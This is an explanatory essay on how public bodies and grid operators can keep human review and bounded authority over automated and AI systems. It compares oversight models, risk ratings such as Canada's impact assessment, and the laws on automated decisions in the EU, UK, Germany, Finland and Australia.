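# Human review and bounded authority for AI in benefits, procurement and grid balancing

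## What human-in-the-loop and bounded authority mean

Human in the loop and bounded authority are two ways for an organisation to keep control of an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must decide or approve before the system's action takes effect. Under bounded authority, the system may act alone, but only within stated limits on its actions, amounts, rates and duration. Outside those limits, a fallback takes over, such as a safe state or a manual procedure. Public bodies and electricity grid operators use both arrangements. Some of their systems are artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, but many apply fixed rules written by hand, and others are optimisers, programs that search for the cheapest or safest option under given constraints.

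No single rule on human approval suits all of this work, because the cases differ too much. If software in a council's post room sends a letter to the wrong team, a clerk forwards it and the mistake causes a day's delay. If a benefits system stops a payment to someone who is entitled to it, the claimant may miss the rent before anyone opens the file. Stopping the payment is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, cuts, suspends or reclaims something from a person or firm. If a power station on the grid fails, the control system has seconds to raise output from other plant.

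If a person must approve every step in all of these cases, the grid instruction comes too late to help, and the council pays staff to check letters that would mostly have arrived anyway. Officials who run high-volume services have argued that they cannot afford such checks. If nobody has to approve anything, the letters and the grid instruction work well enough, but the first person to examine the benefit decision is the claimant who has lost the money.

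### Where the person stands

The usual terms describe the person's position relative to the system. A human in the loop decides or approves before anything happens, so the action waits if the person does nothing. A human on the loop watches while the system acts and can stop or reverse it, but the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part in routine operation.

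Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI and robots in critical infrastructure, treat this difference as the crucial one. A supervisor on the loop can override the system, replacing its output with a different decision, whereas approval in the loop is part of the decision itself. They leave millisecond load balancing on the grid to the machine because people are too slow, but only where engineers have built in safeguards. They put steady operation and predictive maintenance under a human on the loop, and restoring service after a failure under a human in the loop. They also add a mode called human in command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds and the system works within them. This allocation is based on standards and crisis management research, not on trials that compared the modes, so it is best read as a reasoned proposal.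 Sharma and Pursiainen expect a single system to switch between modes or run several at once.

An instruction due in seconds is more awkward than one due in milliseconds, because an engineer might see it in time but could do little more than press "accept".

Having a person watch an automated system has its own weakness, which engineers knew about long before today's AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A person in such a job is still answerable for the system but gets little practice at running it.

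Officials already work under bounded authority. A caseworker may have delegated power to grant a claim but not to write off a debt above a certain sum. A manager cannot sign an order above a spending limit, and a control-room engineer follows procedures that set out which steps to take and when to call a supervisor. In US federal procurement, a contracting officer's written warrant states the limits of what the officer may sign. In each example, a senior person has made part of the decision in advance for a whole class of cases. Bounded authority for a machine works the same way. People use their judgement to set the limit rather than to decide each case, so the limit has to be right.

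Authority in this sense is what an organisation permits a system to do, and to what effect. It is separate from capability, which is what the system is able to do. A language model may be able to write and send a refusal letter, while the agency permits it only to prepare a draft. A very simple device can also have a great deal of authority, such as a relay that cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. A good test score is therefore a reason to consider giving a system more authority, but the organisation still has to grant it.

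### Four stages of automation

The term "in the loop" doesn't specify which part of the work the person does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) produced the first well-known scale of the possibilities in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest of its ten levels the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle levels matter most for public bodies. In the version that engineers now usually cite, level five is the in-the-loop arrangement, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Level six is the on-the-loop arrangement, where the computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.

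The scale was flawed because it had only one dimension. More automation always meant less human control, and full automation looked like the natural goal. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table gives one plausible division for the letter, the benefit and the grid.

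| Stage | Letter | Benefit | Grid instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Software scans the page | Software fetches earnings records | Sensors report frequency and output |
| Analysing | Software predicts the subject | Software compares earnings with the claim and flags a mismatch | Software estimates the shortfall |
| Choosing | Software picks a team | A caseworker decides whether to stop the payment | Software picks plant, within limits that engineers set |
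| Acting | Software forwards the letter | Software changes the payment and sends the notice | Software sends the instruction |

The benefits system in the table has a human in the loop, but software does three-quarters of the work and the caseworker's approval covers only one row. If the earnings record belongs to someone else with the same name, the mismatch on the screen will look genuine, and a careful caseworker may well approve a wrong decision. The approval protects the claimant only if the caseworker can open the underlying records and has time to do so. A description of a system as "human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the stage at which the human acts.

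Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging each level of automation first by how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. A designer who follows this order may leave a stage partly manual even where the machine performs it well, because staff who never do the work cannot take over when the machine fails.

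### Five roles for the user

AI agents make the division harder to draw. These programs pursue a goal through a series of actions, using other software as tools, and may gather, analyse, choose and act dozens of times within one task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies agents by the role left to the user. It describes one imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping the model, tools and request for a research report the same.

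A user acting as an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any point. A consultant lets the agent lead and answers its questions, but may be unable to take direct control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks something such as a password, or reaches an action that needs a signature. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

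The agent stays the same throughout the exercise, which supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from capability. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and little autonomy.

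The approver's role can be much weaker than that of a human in the loop in the strict sense, who approves every decision of a given kind. Feng's approver sees only what the agent brings forward, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also warn that users who lose interest may approve requests without reading them. A public body can avoid part of the problem by listing the actions that always need approval itself, instead of leaving the selection to the agent.

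*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the five roles but scores the agent's authority to act as a separate item, from read-only access to full power to execute transactions. A top score on any one item puts the whole system in the highest risk tier, so an agent that can execute payments is in that tier even if a person approves each one. The scoring is the framework's own construction, illustrated with an example and not tested against outcomes. Scoring authority separately is still sound, because an approval step can fail, and the consequences then depend on what the agent has the power to do.

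### The UAE's plan for half of government services

People disagree about how far a government can go in this direction, and much of the argument now concerns the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2026 its Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. He said the government would judge departments by how quickly they adopted AI as well as by the quality of the work.

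In May the UAE Cabinet approved a first list of services, told each ministry to form a team under its own minister, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government then announced assistants for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. In August a national committee issued a design guide, whose principles include getting a customer's consent before an agent acts, and in October the government opened a laboratory to test services before launch.

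The services already running are more modest than the April announcement. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency, takes its examples largely from individual emirates, not from the federal government that made the pledge. Ajman completed a trade licence renewal with agentic AI in July. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as "AI-enhanced, autonomous", but a payment reconciliation framework supports 13 of those 16. This work is mostly routine, and the customer usually wants the result.

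The target has also become looser. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November is for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A service in which an agent fills in a form and an official decides would presumably count, which would make the goal far more attainable. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, said that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, especially simple ones in high volume. He thought that trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

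Critics responded to the plan as first announced. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Beware of Government by AI*, called it "reckless". They argue that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's harms one. They also argue that a chain of automated steps hides the cause of an error, and the citizen has to prove that the machine was wrong. They point to benefit scandals in the Netherlands and Australia, each involving a single system in a single agency. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* objected that such systems would face little oversight in a country with limited press freedom and no democratic checks.

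Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, has since described limits that meet part of this criticism. According to Gulf News's *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*, he said officials had mapped all government services and were not considering agents for the about 30 per cent that carried more risk than the government would tolerate. He called decisions that affect a person's livelihood "a red line". He compared agents' permissions to a bank's authority levels and its "maker and checker" rule, under which one person enters a transaction and another approves it. Every federal agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions for continuous audit by people and other AI systems.

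The authority levels and the red line are bounded authority in the sense used here. The control tower is a weaker protection because auditors who read a log can find a bad decision and have it corrected, but the decision may already have affected the claimant. Unless the auditors can also halt the agent, they have less control than Feng's observer, who has an off-switch.

Mira, a planned government assistant, is a hard case for the red line. It is due to open to the public in March 2027 and will deal first with work permits and passports, among other services, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A foreign worker's livelihood depends on a permit, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh had already imagined a migrant whose residency renewal fails because the system cannot read the employer's filings. The red line holds if Mira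 collects the documents and grants straightforward renewals while an official decides every refusal. Letting Mira refuse applications alone, or leave them stuck with no official to take them up, would cross it. The government could meet its 50 per cent target either way, because the target counts services regardless of the stage at which the agent works.

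## Rating what is at stake in each decision

A government needs to rate each decision or action by an assistant like Mira separately, because granting a permit and refusing one require different authority.

The stakes should be rated separately for each decision, because a benefits agency may use the same software both to sort its mail and to stop payments. If the agency rates everything by sector, as work that affects people's income, it will pay officials to check where letters go. If it rates the software by its main use, which is clerical, the software will stop payments without human review. Checking legal risk classes, such as those in the EU's AI Act and the US rules on "high-impact" AI, is a separate step.

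Canada's federal government also bases its rule on the decision, requiring departments to assess any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that forwards email to an inbox by keyword. It includes software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, even if an officer makes the final decision. Software that only shows an officer matched records is also in scope, which would cover an earnings check that flags a mismatch.

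The technology a system uses is a poor guide to what is at stake in its decisions. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, point out that the same language model may summarise articles and support clinical decisions. Similarly, they note that a fraud-detection algorithm needs fewer safeguards if it flags a transaction for a person to review than if it can decline the transaction itself.

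Rating steps one at a time can understate what is at stake in each. A misdirected letter usually causes a day's delay, but if the letter is an appeal with a deadline, the claimant may lose the right to be heard. Liu and colleagues account for this with an item called temporal coupling, whose rating rises from isolated actions to chained workflows to continuous feedback loops. A sensible rule is that a step's rating should include the stakes of whatever follows from it without a further check.

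### Seven factors

Severity is what the person or firm stands to lose if the decision is wrong. It depends on their circumstances as well as the amount of money involved. A late payment hurts a claimant without savings far more than one with savings. The agency often can't tell whether a claimant has savings, so it should rate severity as if they have none. The higher the severity, the stronger the case for having a person decide before anything takes effect and limiting the system to gathering and analysing information.

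Reversibility refers to whether staff can undo the harm a decision causes, since they can nearly always correct the database record. An agency can restore a payment in minutes, but that doesn't give back a tenancy the claimant lost in the meantime. A human on the loop may be enough if staff can undo the effect fully and soon, but otherwise a person has to approve the decision before it takes effect.

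Human approval is possible only when there is enough time for it before harm occurs. On the grid there often isn't, so engineers set limits in advance. A benefit refusal that can wait a week leaves time for approval. The agency may lack the staff to review it, but that is a problem of cost, and the agency should not record the decision as urgent because of it.

Scale matters most when one error repeats. Ten caseworkers who misunderstand a regulation will probably misunderstand it in different ways, and a colleague may correct some of them. Software repeats the same misreading in every claim the error affects. Approving cases one by one is a weak safeguard, because each wrong decision can look reasonable on its own. Better safeguards are a gradual launch and a cap on how many cases the system may settle before someone examines the results.

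Some errors come to light without any effort from the agency, as when a team sends back a letter that was routed to it by mistake. But a claimant who is wrongly refused may assume the decision is correct, and one who gets too much money has little reason to complain. If errors are likely to stay hidden, a low complaint rate is no reason to widen the system's authority. Staff need to check a sample of its decisions, including the favourable ones, even where each case is small.

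Discretion is the room the law leaves for judgement. A rule that a claimant must be 18 leaves none, so a machine can apply it as well as an official can. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment takes judgement, and the official who decides should be able to defend the answer. Canada's scope guide excludes systems that apply clear legal criteria, such as an age limit, without replacing judgement. That exclusion is too generous on its own, because a wrong date of birth can still leave someone without the benefit.

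The last factor is how well the affected person can contest the decision. A good appeals process gives reasons, costs little and produces an answer before the harm is done. An agency can allow a system somewhat more authority where such a process exists, but a right of appeal shouldn't offset a severe loss in the rating, because the claimant still has to find the mistake and get it corrected. Some people, such as those in a household that loses power, can't contest the decision in time to prevent the harm.

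Adding these factors into one score would lose most of their value, because they require different controls. Severity, reversibility and discretion affect whether a person should make the decision, and the time available affects whether that is possible. Repetition and hidden errors require caps and sampling, whether a person or the AI decides.

### Canada's four levels

Canada uses a score to rate the impact of automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, ties human involvement to the impact level. It covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning and applies to about 97 federal institutions, though not to the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute exempts it. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials,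 according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

A department finds its level by filling in the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 52 for the effects of the decision, 55 for the data, 54 for the project, system and algorithm combined, and 8 for a single question about the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If a department scores at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

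The requirements below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendment. Some clause numbers differ in the final directive, so a department should check its exact wording.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | High, possibly ongoing, difficult to reverse | Very high, perpetual, irreversible |
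| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | As Level I | Notice also points to a published explanation of the system | As Level III |
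| Explanation | General account, published | Also individual reasons for any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 text already placed the threshold for human involvement between Levels II and III. It required no notice at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II, and the draft added both requirements. The draft also required departments to record complaints and staff overrides and act on what they found.

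A Level II system may refuse a benefit without a person deciding, provided that the claimant gets reasons. The boundary with Level III is therefore the most important threshold in the scheme, and the mitigation deduction can move a system across it. For example, a system that scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts it in Level II, where it may decide alone. Better audit trails and consultation help people to find errors and appeal against them, but they don't ensure that an official reviews the case before the refusal takes effect.

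A total score can also understate severity. A system with the maximum score on every question about the decision and its effects, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is in Level II. A real system would also get points for its data and design, but even with the gravest possible effects it would need about 25 more points to reach Level III.

In Canada, the type of decision determines whether the directive applies, but the department then gives the whole project a single level. If a project both grants and refuses claims, that level may be too low for the refusals and too high for the grants. The department can avoid this by assessing the two separately.

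### Matching risk to oversight

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a simpler scheme, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk, a human on the loop for low risk, and a human in command above both. Its examples come mostly from medicine. In one, a researcher confirms the software's choice of patients for a clinical trial. In another, software on its own processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on those it can't handle.

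Kandikatla and Radeljić's scheme differs from Canada's at moderate risk, where they want a person in the loop and Canada lets the system act. Their rule is safer for a benefit refusal, but for a service with a million small decisions it could be very expensive, and the reviewers might stop reading the cases. They accept that review causes delay and may hinder urgent decisions, but none of their three categories is specifically for actions that are both dangerous and urgent, as much of grid control is. They also consider financial fraud detection suitable for a human on the loop. That is reasonable for an alert, but freezing an account because of an alert is a separate action with higher stakes.

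In the framework from Liu and colleagues, one top score decides the tier, so low scores on other items can't dilute it as they can in Canada's total. The framework also averages its twelve items, each scored from one to three, but the average never changes the result because a single two already makes the agent medium risk. The rule puts too many systems in the top tier. Public-facing reach scores a three, so a chatbot that gives a library's opening hours lands in the same tier as an agent that stops benefits. A public body using this rule would place nearly all its citizen-facing services in the top tier and would still have to decide which of them need human review.

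The schemes from Kandikatla and Radeljić and from Liu and colleagues are proposals, without evidence that their tiers predict harm. There is wider agreement that oversight should be proportionate to risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

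### Five actions rated

The author assigned the ratings in the table without using a published scheme. Each rating assumes ordinary conditions and a single action: one scanned letter, one refused claim, one competition for a contract, one instruction to a grid battery to charge or discharge, or one adjustment of a few seconds to a green light.

| Factor (author's own rating) | Routing a document | Refusing a benefit | Ranking bids | Dispatching a battery | Changing a signal's timing |
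|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low, unless a deadline is running | High | Medium to high | Low alone, high if the grid is already short | Low while safe crossing times hold |
| Reversibility | Easy | Payment yes, lost home no | Easy before the contract, hard after | Mostly, by the next instruction | Easy, at the next cycle |
| Time before harm | Days | Days to weeks | Weeks | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
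| Reach of one error | Every letter of that type | Every claimant in the same position | Every bidder, or every contest using the same template | Every battery on the same software | Every junction on the same plan |
| Chance of notice | High | Low to medium | Low | High for a power fault, low for a poor price | Medium: queues show, long waits on foot may not |
| Discretion | Little | None to a great deal, by ground of refusal | Much on quality, none on price | Little within engineers' limits | Little once engineers set priorities |
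| Means of contesting | Ask again | Appeal, often without the money meanwhile | Formal challenge, costly and brief | Owner can dispute payment later; customers have little recourse | Complaint afterwards |
| Acceptable authority | Act alone, with sampling; a person takes letters with deadlines | Prepare the file; an official decides | Check prices and suggest an order; a panel decides | Act alone within fixed limits on power and duration | Act alone within fixed minimum and maximum times |

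The ratings for the benefit claim and the battery instruction differ most, although a serious error in either can do great harm. An official has time to read the claim, but there is no time to review the battery instruction, so protection against a bad one has to come from limits and a fallback. On a single scale from low to high risk, both would rank near the top and be assigned a person in the loop.

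Changing one factor can change how much human review a decision needs. If the operator draws up the battery's schedule a day ahead, an engineer has hours to review it and can approve it as a whole. If a city replaces the timing plan for every junction overnight, one mistake affects the whole network, so a traffic engineer should sign off the plan first. A clerical check on bids, such as whether each includes a price, needs much less human attention than judging which bidder has the better design.

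Some of these ratings are open to dispute. A procurement lawyer might rate the chance of a mistake being noticed higher for bids, since losing firms have money at stake and look for mistakes. Officials who disagree can argue about that one rating more easily than about a total of 53 per cent, and they can see which control would change.

### Where ratings go wrong

Engin and Hand object to fixed tiers mainly because the tiers hide differences and miss gradual change. Canada's brackets illustrate the first problem. Systems that score 27 and 49 per cent face the same rules, while one that scores 51 needs a person to make every final decision. Two systems can also reach the same total, and so the same level, for unrelated reasons. A system that gets most of its points from sensitive data needs tight security, while one that gets them from the harm it can do is more likely to need an official.

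Gradual change is harder to deal with. Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring tools that lenders introduced as decision support. The tools came to make the decisions in practice because reviewers deferred to them, but they were still labelled decision support. Canada's scope guide lists a new client group, a related service and better analytical capability as reasons to reassess, and it exempts retraining that has no significant effect on how the system functions. The list covers changes to the system and its use, so it could easily miss staff who have stopped disagreeing with the output. A scheduled review might catch that if the department counts overrides.

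Engin and Hand would continuously track three things: who holds authority to decide, how far the process runs without people, and who answers for the result. They would keep categories on top of these measures, much as doctors use thresholds of body mass index to define obesity. They also warn that changing the categories too often causes confusion of its own. Their paper is an argument with illustrations, and it doesn't show that such tracking would have caught the credit-scoring problem sooner. A modest version of their idea, keeping the separate factor ratings next to the tier and looking at both when something changes, takes little effort to adopt.

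Self-rating is the more serious weakness. The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, and if the score just reaches Level III, an official must spend time on every case and the deputy head must sign. This gives departments an incentive to score low, although it doesn't prove that they do. The instructions also lower the scores of departments acting in good faith, because a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, and much is unknown at the start of a project. Canada requires a second assessment before launch, which should replace the early guesses, but any answer that is still unknown keeps its low score. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until someone finds out.

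Officials have also lacked a clear standard to rate against. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one (transcript on openparliament.ca). In the review that led to the 2023 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat left the scoring of the questionnaire for later.

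Defenders of self-rating usually argue that outsiders can see the ratings. Canadian departments must publish the final assessment on a government website, where a claimant's adviser or a journalist can compare the answers with what the system does. This works only if the answers are informative and somebody reads them. During the same review, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to improve the published assessments, make them easier to find, and create a public register of systems.

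Outside review is a stronger check because it assigns the reading to a named expert. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed peer review among the directive's challenges. Under the 2023 text, departments had to publish the review, or a summary of it, before launch. Under the 2024 draft, experts would also examine the impact assessment, which is the right remedy for an understated score. The reviewers' independence is less certain, because the senior official responsible for the programme is also responsible for consulting them, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows outside vendors to do the work. The guide also recommends consulting affected groups where possible, and they may know about harms that a technical expert would miss.

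Level I requires no outside review, so a department that understates a system's risk enough to reach that level also avoids the expert who might have noticed the understatement. The Secretariat could address this by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers the department did not choose.

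## What the law lets a machine decide alone

The law may require human involvement even where a careful rating suggests that a system could safely decide alone, and it permits some automated decisions that such a rating would leave to an official. For decisions about people, legislators have taken three main approaches. The EU restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. The UK permits most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. Germany and Finland let their authorities automate decisions that require no discretion.

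### The EU's restriction

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has such effects, but sending a letter to the wrong team usually doesn't. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

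Public bodies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, because a benefit isn't a contract and a claimant who needs the money for rent can't consent freely. Article 22 guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision when it rests on contract or consent. When it rests on an authorising law, that law has to supply the safeguards, so a claimant's right to reach an official depends largely on national legislation.

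An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had decided. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

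The reasoning probably extends to benefits. If a contractor supplies a fraud score and caseworkers stop nearly every payment it flags, the contractor may legally be making the decision and would need to fit one of the exceptions. The Court didn't say what rate of agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score. An agency that records how often its caseworkers depart from the score will have some evidence if a claimant brings a challenge.

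### The UK's safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let a machine make most of the significant decisions it makes about people. It must give those people information about each decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a shift from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog.

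The new regime is much stricter for sensitive data, such as health records, than for other data. A solely automated decision can use such data only if the person has given explicit consent, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A disability benefit claim usually includes medical evidence, so a British agency that wants to refuse such claims automatically faces nearly the same restrictions as before.

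A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The test is looser for the intelligence services, where a person need only have had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. For other organisations, an unused opportunity is presumably not enough. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, that declare whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful. They could therefore reclassify a cursory check as meaningful without changing the check itself.

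The ICO published its guidance on these articles as a draft on 31 March 2026, with comments open until 29 May. In the accompanying impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO promises a revised assessment with the final version. Organisations should check for that final version before relying on the draft's wording. As Inside Privacy summarises the draft, reviewers must take an active part and have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer finishes before any real case arrives. The draft also recognises that the same decision, such as freezing a bank account, can be serious for one person and trivial for another. It encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell who would be seriously affected.

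The ICO's draft excludes systems that merely apply rules a person has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. A benefits agency might read this as exempting every refusal under a fixed rule, which would deprive claimants of all four safeguards. That reading is risky because a refused claim matters far more than a declined card and the draft uses a broad notion of a decision. The ICO should settle the point in the final text.

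The ICO has also found that organisations misjudge their own systems. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the tools were often making the decisions with no meaningful human involvement. This weakens a claim in the ICO's impact assessment, which partly attributes the low reported use of automated decisions (1 per cent of UK businesses in 2024) to the many systems that keep some human involvement. Some of the businesses that reported no automated decisions may have made the same mistake.

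### Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion about what to do nor a margin of judgement, such as an examiner has in marking a paper. Many vague legal terms leave no margin of judgement in the legal sense, because German courts interpret them without deferring to the official. These terms therefore do not rule out full automation, even though they may be hard for a computer to apply.

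Most German benefits come under the Social Code, not Section 35a. The equivalent section there, 31a of Book X, allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This gives the agency more room than Section 35a does to decide which cases need a person. Both laws also require an agency that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that the person has stated and the automated process would miss. If a claimant writes "my employer reported the wrong month" in a free-text box, the agency must therefore consider it, even if the software has no field for it.

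Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, an authority may automate a decision only if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official can judge whether a claimant had a good reason for leaving a job, and software can then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. The system must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a model that learns its own rules from past cases. An individual must be able to ask for a correction free of charge, unless the decision grants what the person asked for.

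New Zealand's government has promised a similar limit. When Parliament passed a bill on 29 May 2026 to widen automation in welfare, the minister said the ministry would use automation for straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026).

### Australia automates discretion

In Australia, by contrast, a bill lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The decisions include "evaluative determinations", which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines as exercising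 a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. In their submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised this.

The government says the computer will follow a decision tree. For each evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish a standard operating procedure that lists objective circumstances and the outcome of each. Some circumstances always produce a yes, others always a no, and a case that fits none of them goes to a person. For example, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the computer could approve a cheap item of assistive technology that is on an approved list and consistent with the participant's plan. The chief executive must be satisfied that the tree produces the same answer as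 a human decision-maker in the same position would.

This is a real limit, and it would exclude a language model that weighs each file in its own way. Its weakness is in the cases that do match a branch. Suppose a listed circumstance always leads to a refusal, and a participant in that circumstance also has a rare condition for which an official would have made an exception. The computer would not refer the case, because the tree does not check for the condition. Germany's duty to consider what the person has said is designed for this situation, and a similar duty would have improved the Australian bill.

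Correcting a wrong decision may also be difficult. The chief executive can replace the computer's decision with a better one but can't delegate that power. Brennan and colleagues expect backlogs, and say that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. They also suspect that the bill removes internal review, in which another officer looks at the decision again. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that review rights stay the same because the law treats the computer's decision as the chief executive's own. But Brennan and colleagues say that the chief executive can't review their own decisions under the existing Act, so treating the computer's decision this way may be what rules out internal review. Appeal to an outside tribunal should still be possible. Brennan and colleagues say that the tribunal changed the agency's decision in 73 per cent of NDIS cases in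 2024–25. That figure isn't the agency's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it is a reason to protect review.

Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) reported that the Senate had voted 28 to 12 for it the night before, hours after the government produced 63 amendments. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no amendment to the automation rules, but it does list a new duty to tell participants that they owe a debt and why, with 28 days to respond. This should help people challenge a wrong calculation, whether a person or a computer made it.

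An earlier round of amendments in July requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days is hardly enough time to get a flawed decision tree changed. The amendments also require an independent review in 2029, which must cover review and appeal rights.

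The bill is now an Act, but some of its amendments have yet to commence, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2013). Under the timetable in the Parliamentary Library's briefing, the automation powers start a week after Royal Assent, so they are probably already in force. They will affect participants only once the chief executive sets up an arrangement.

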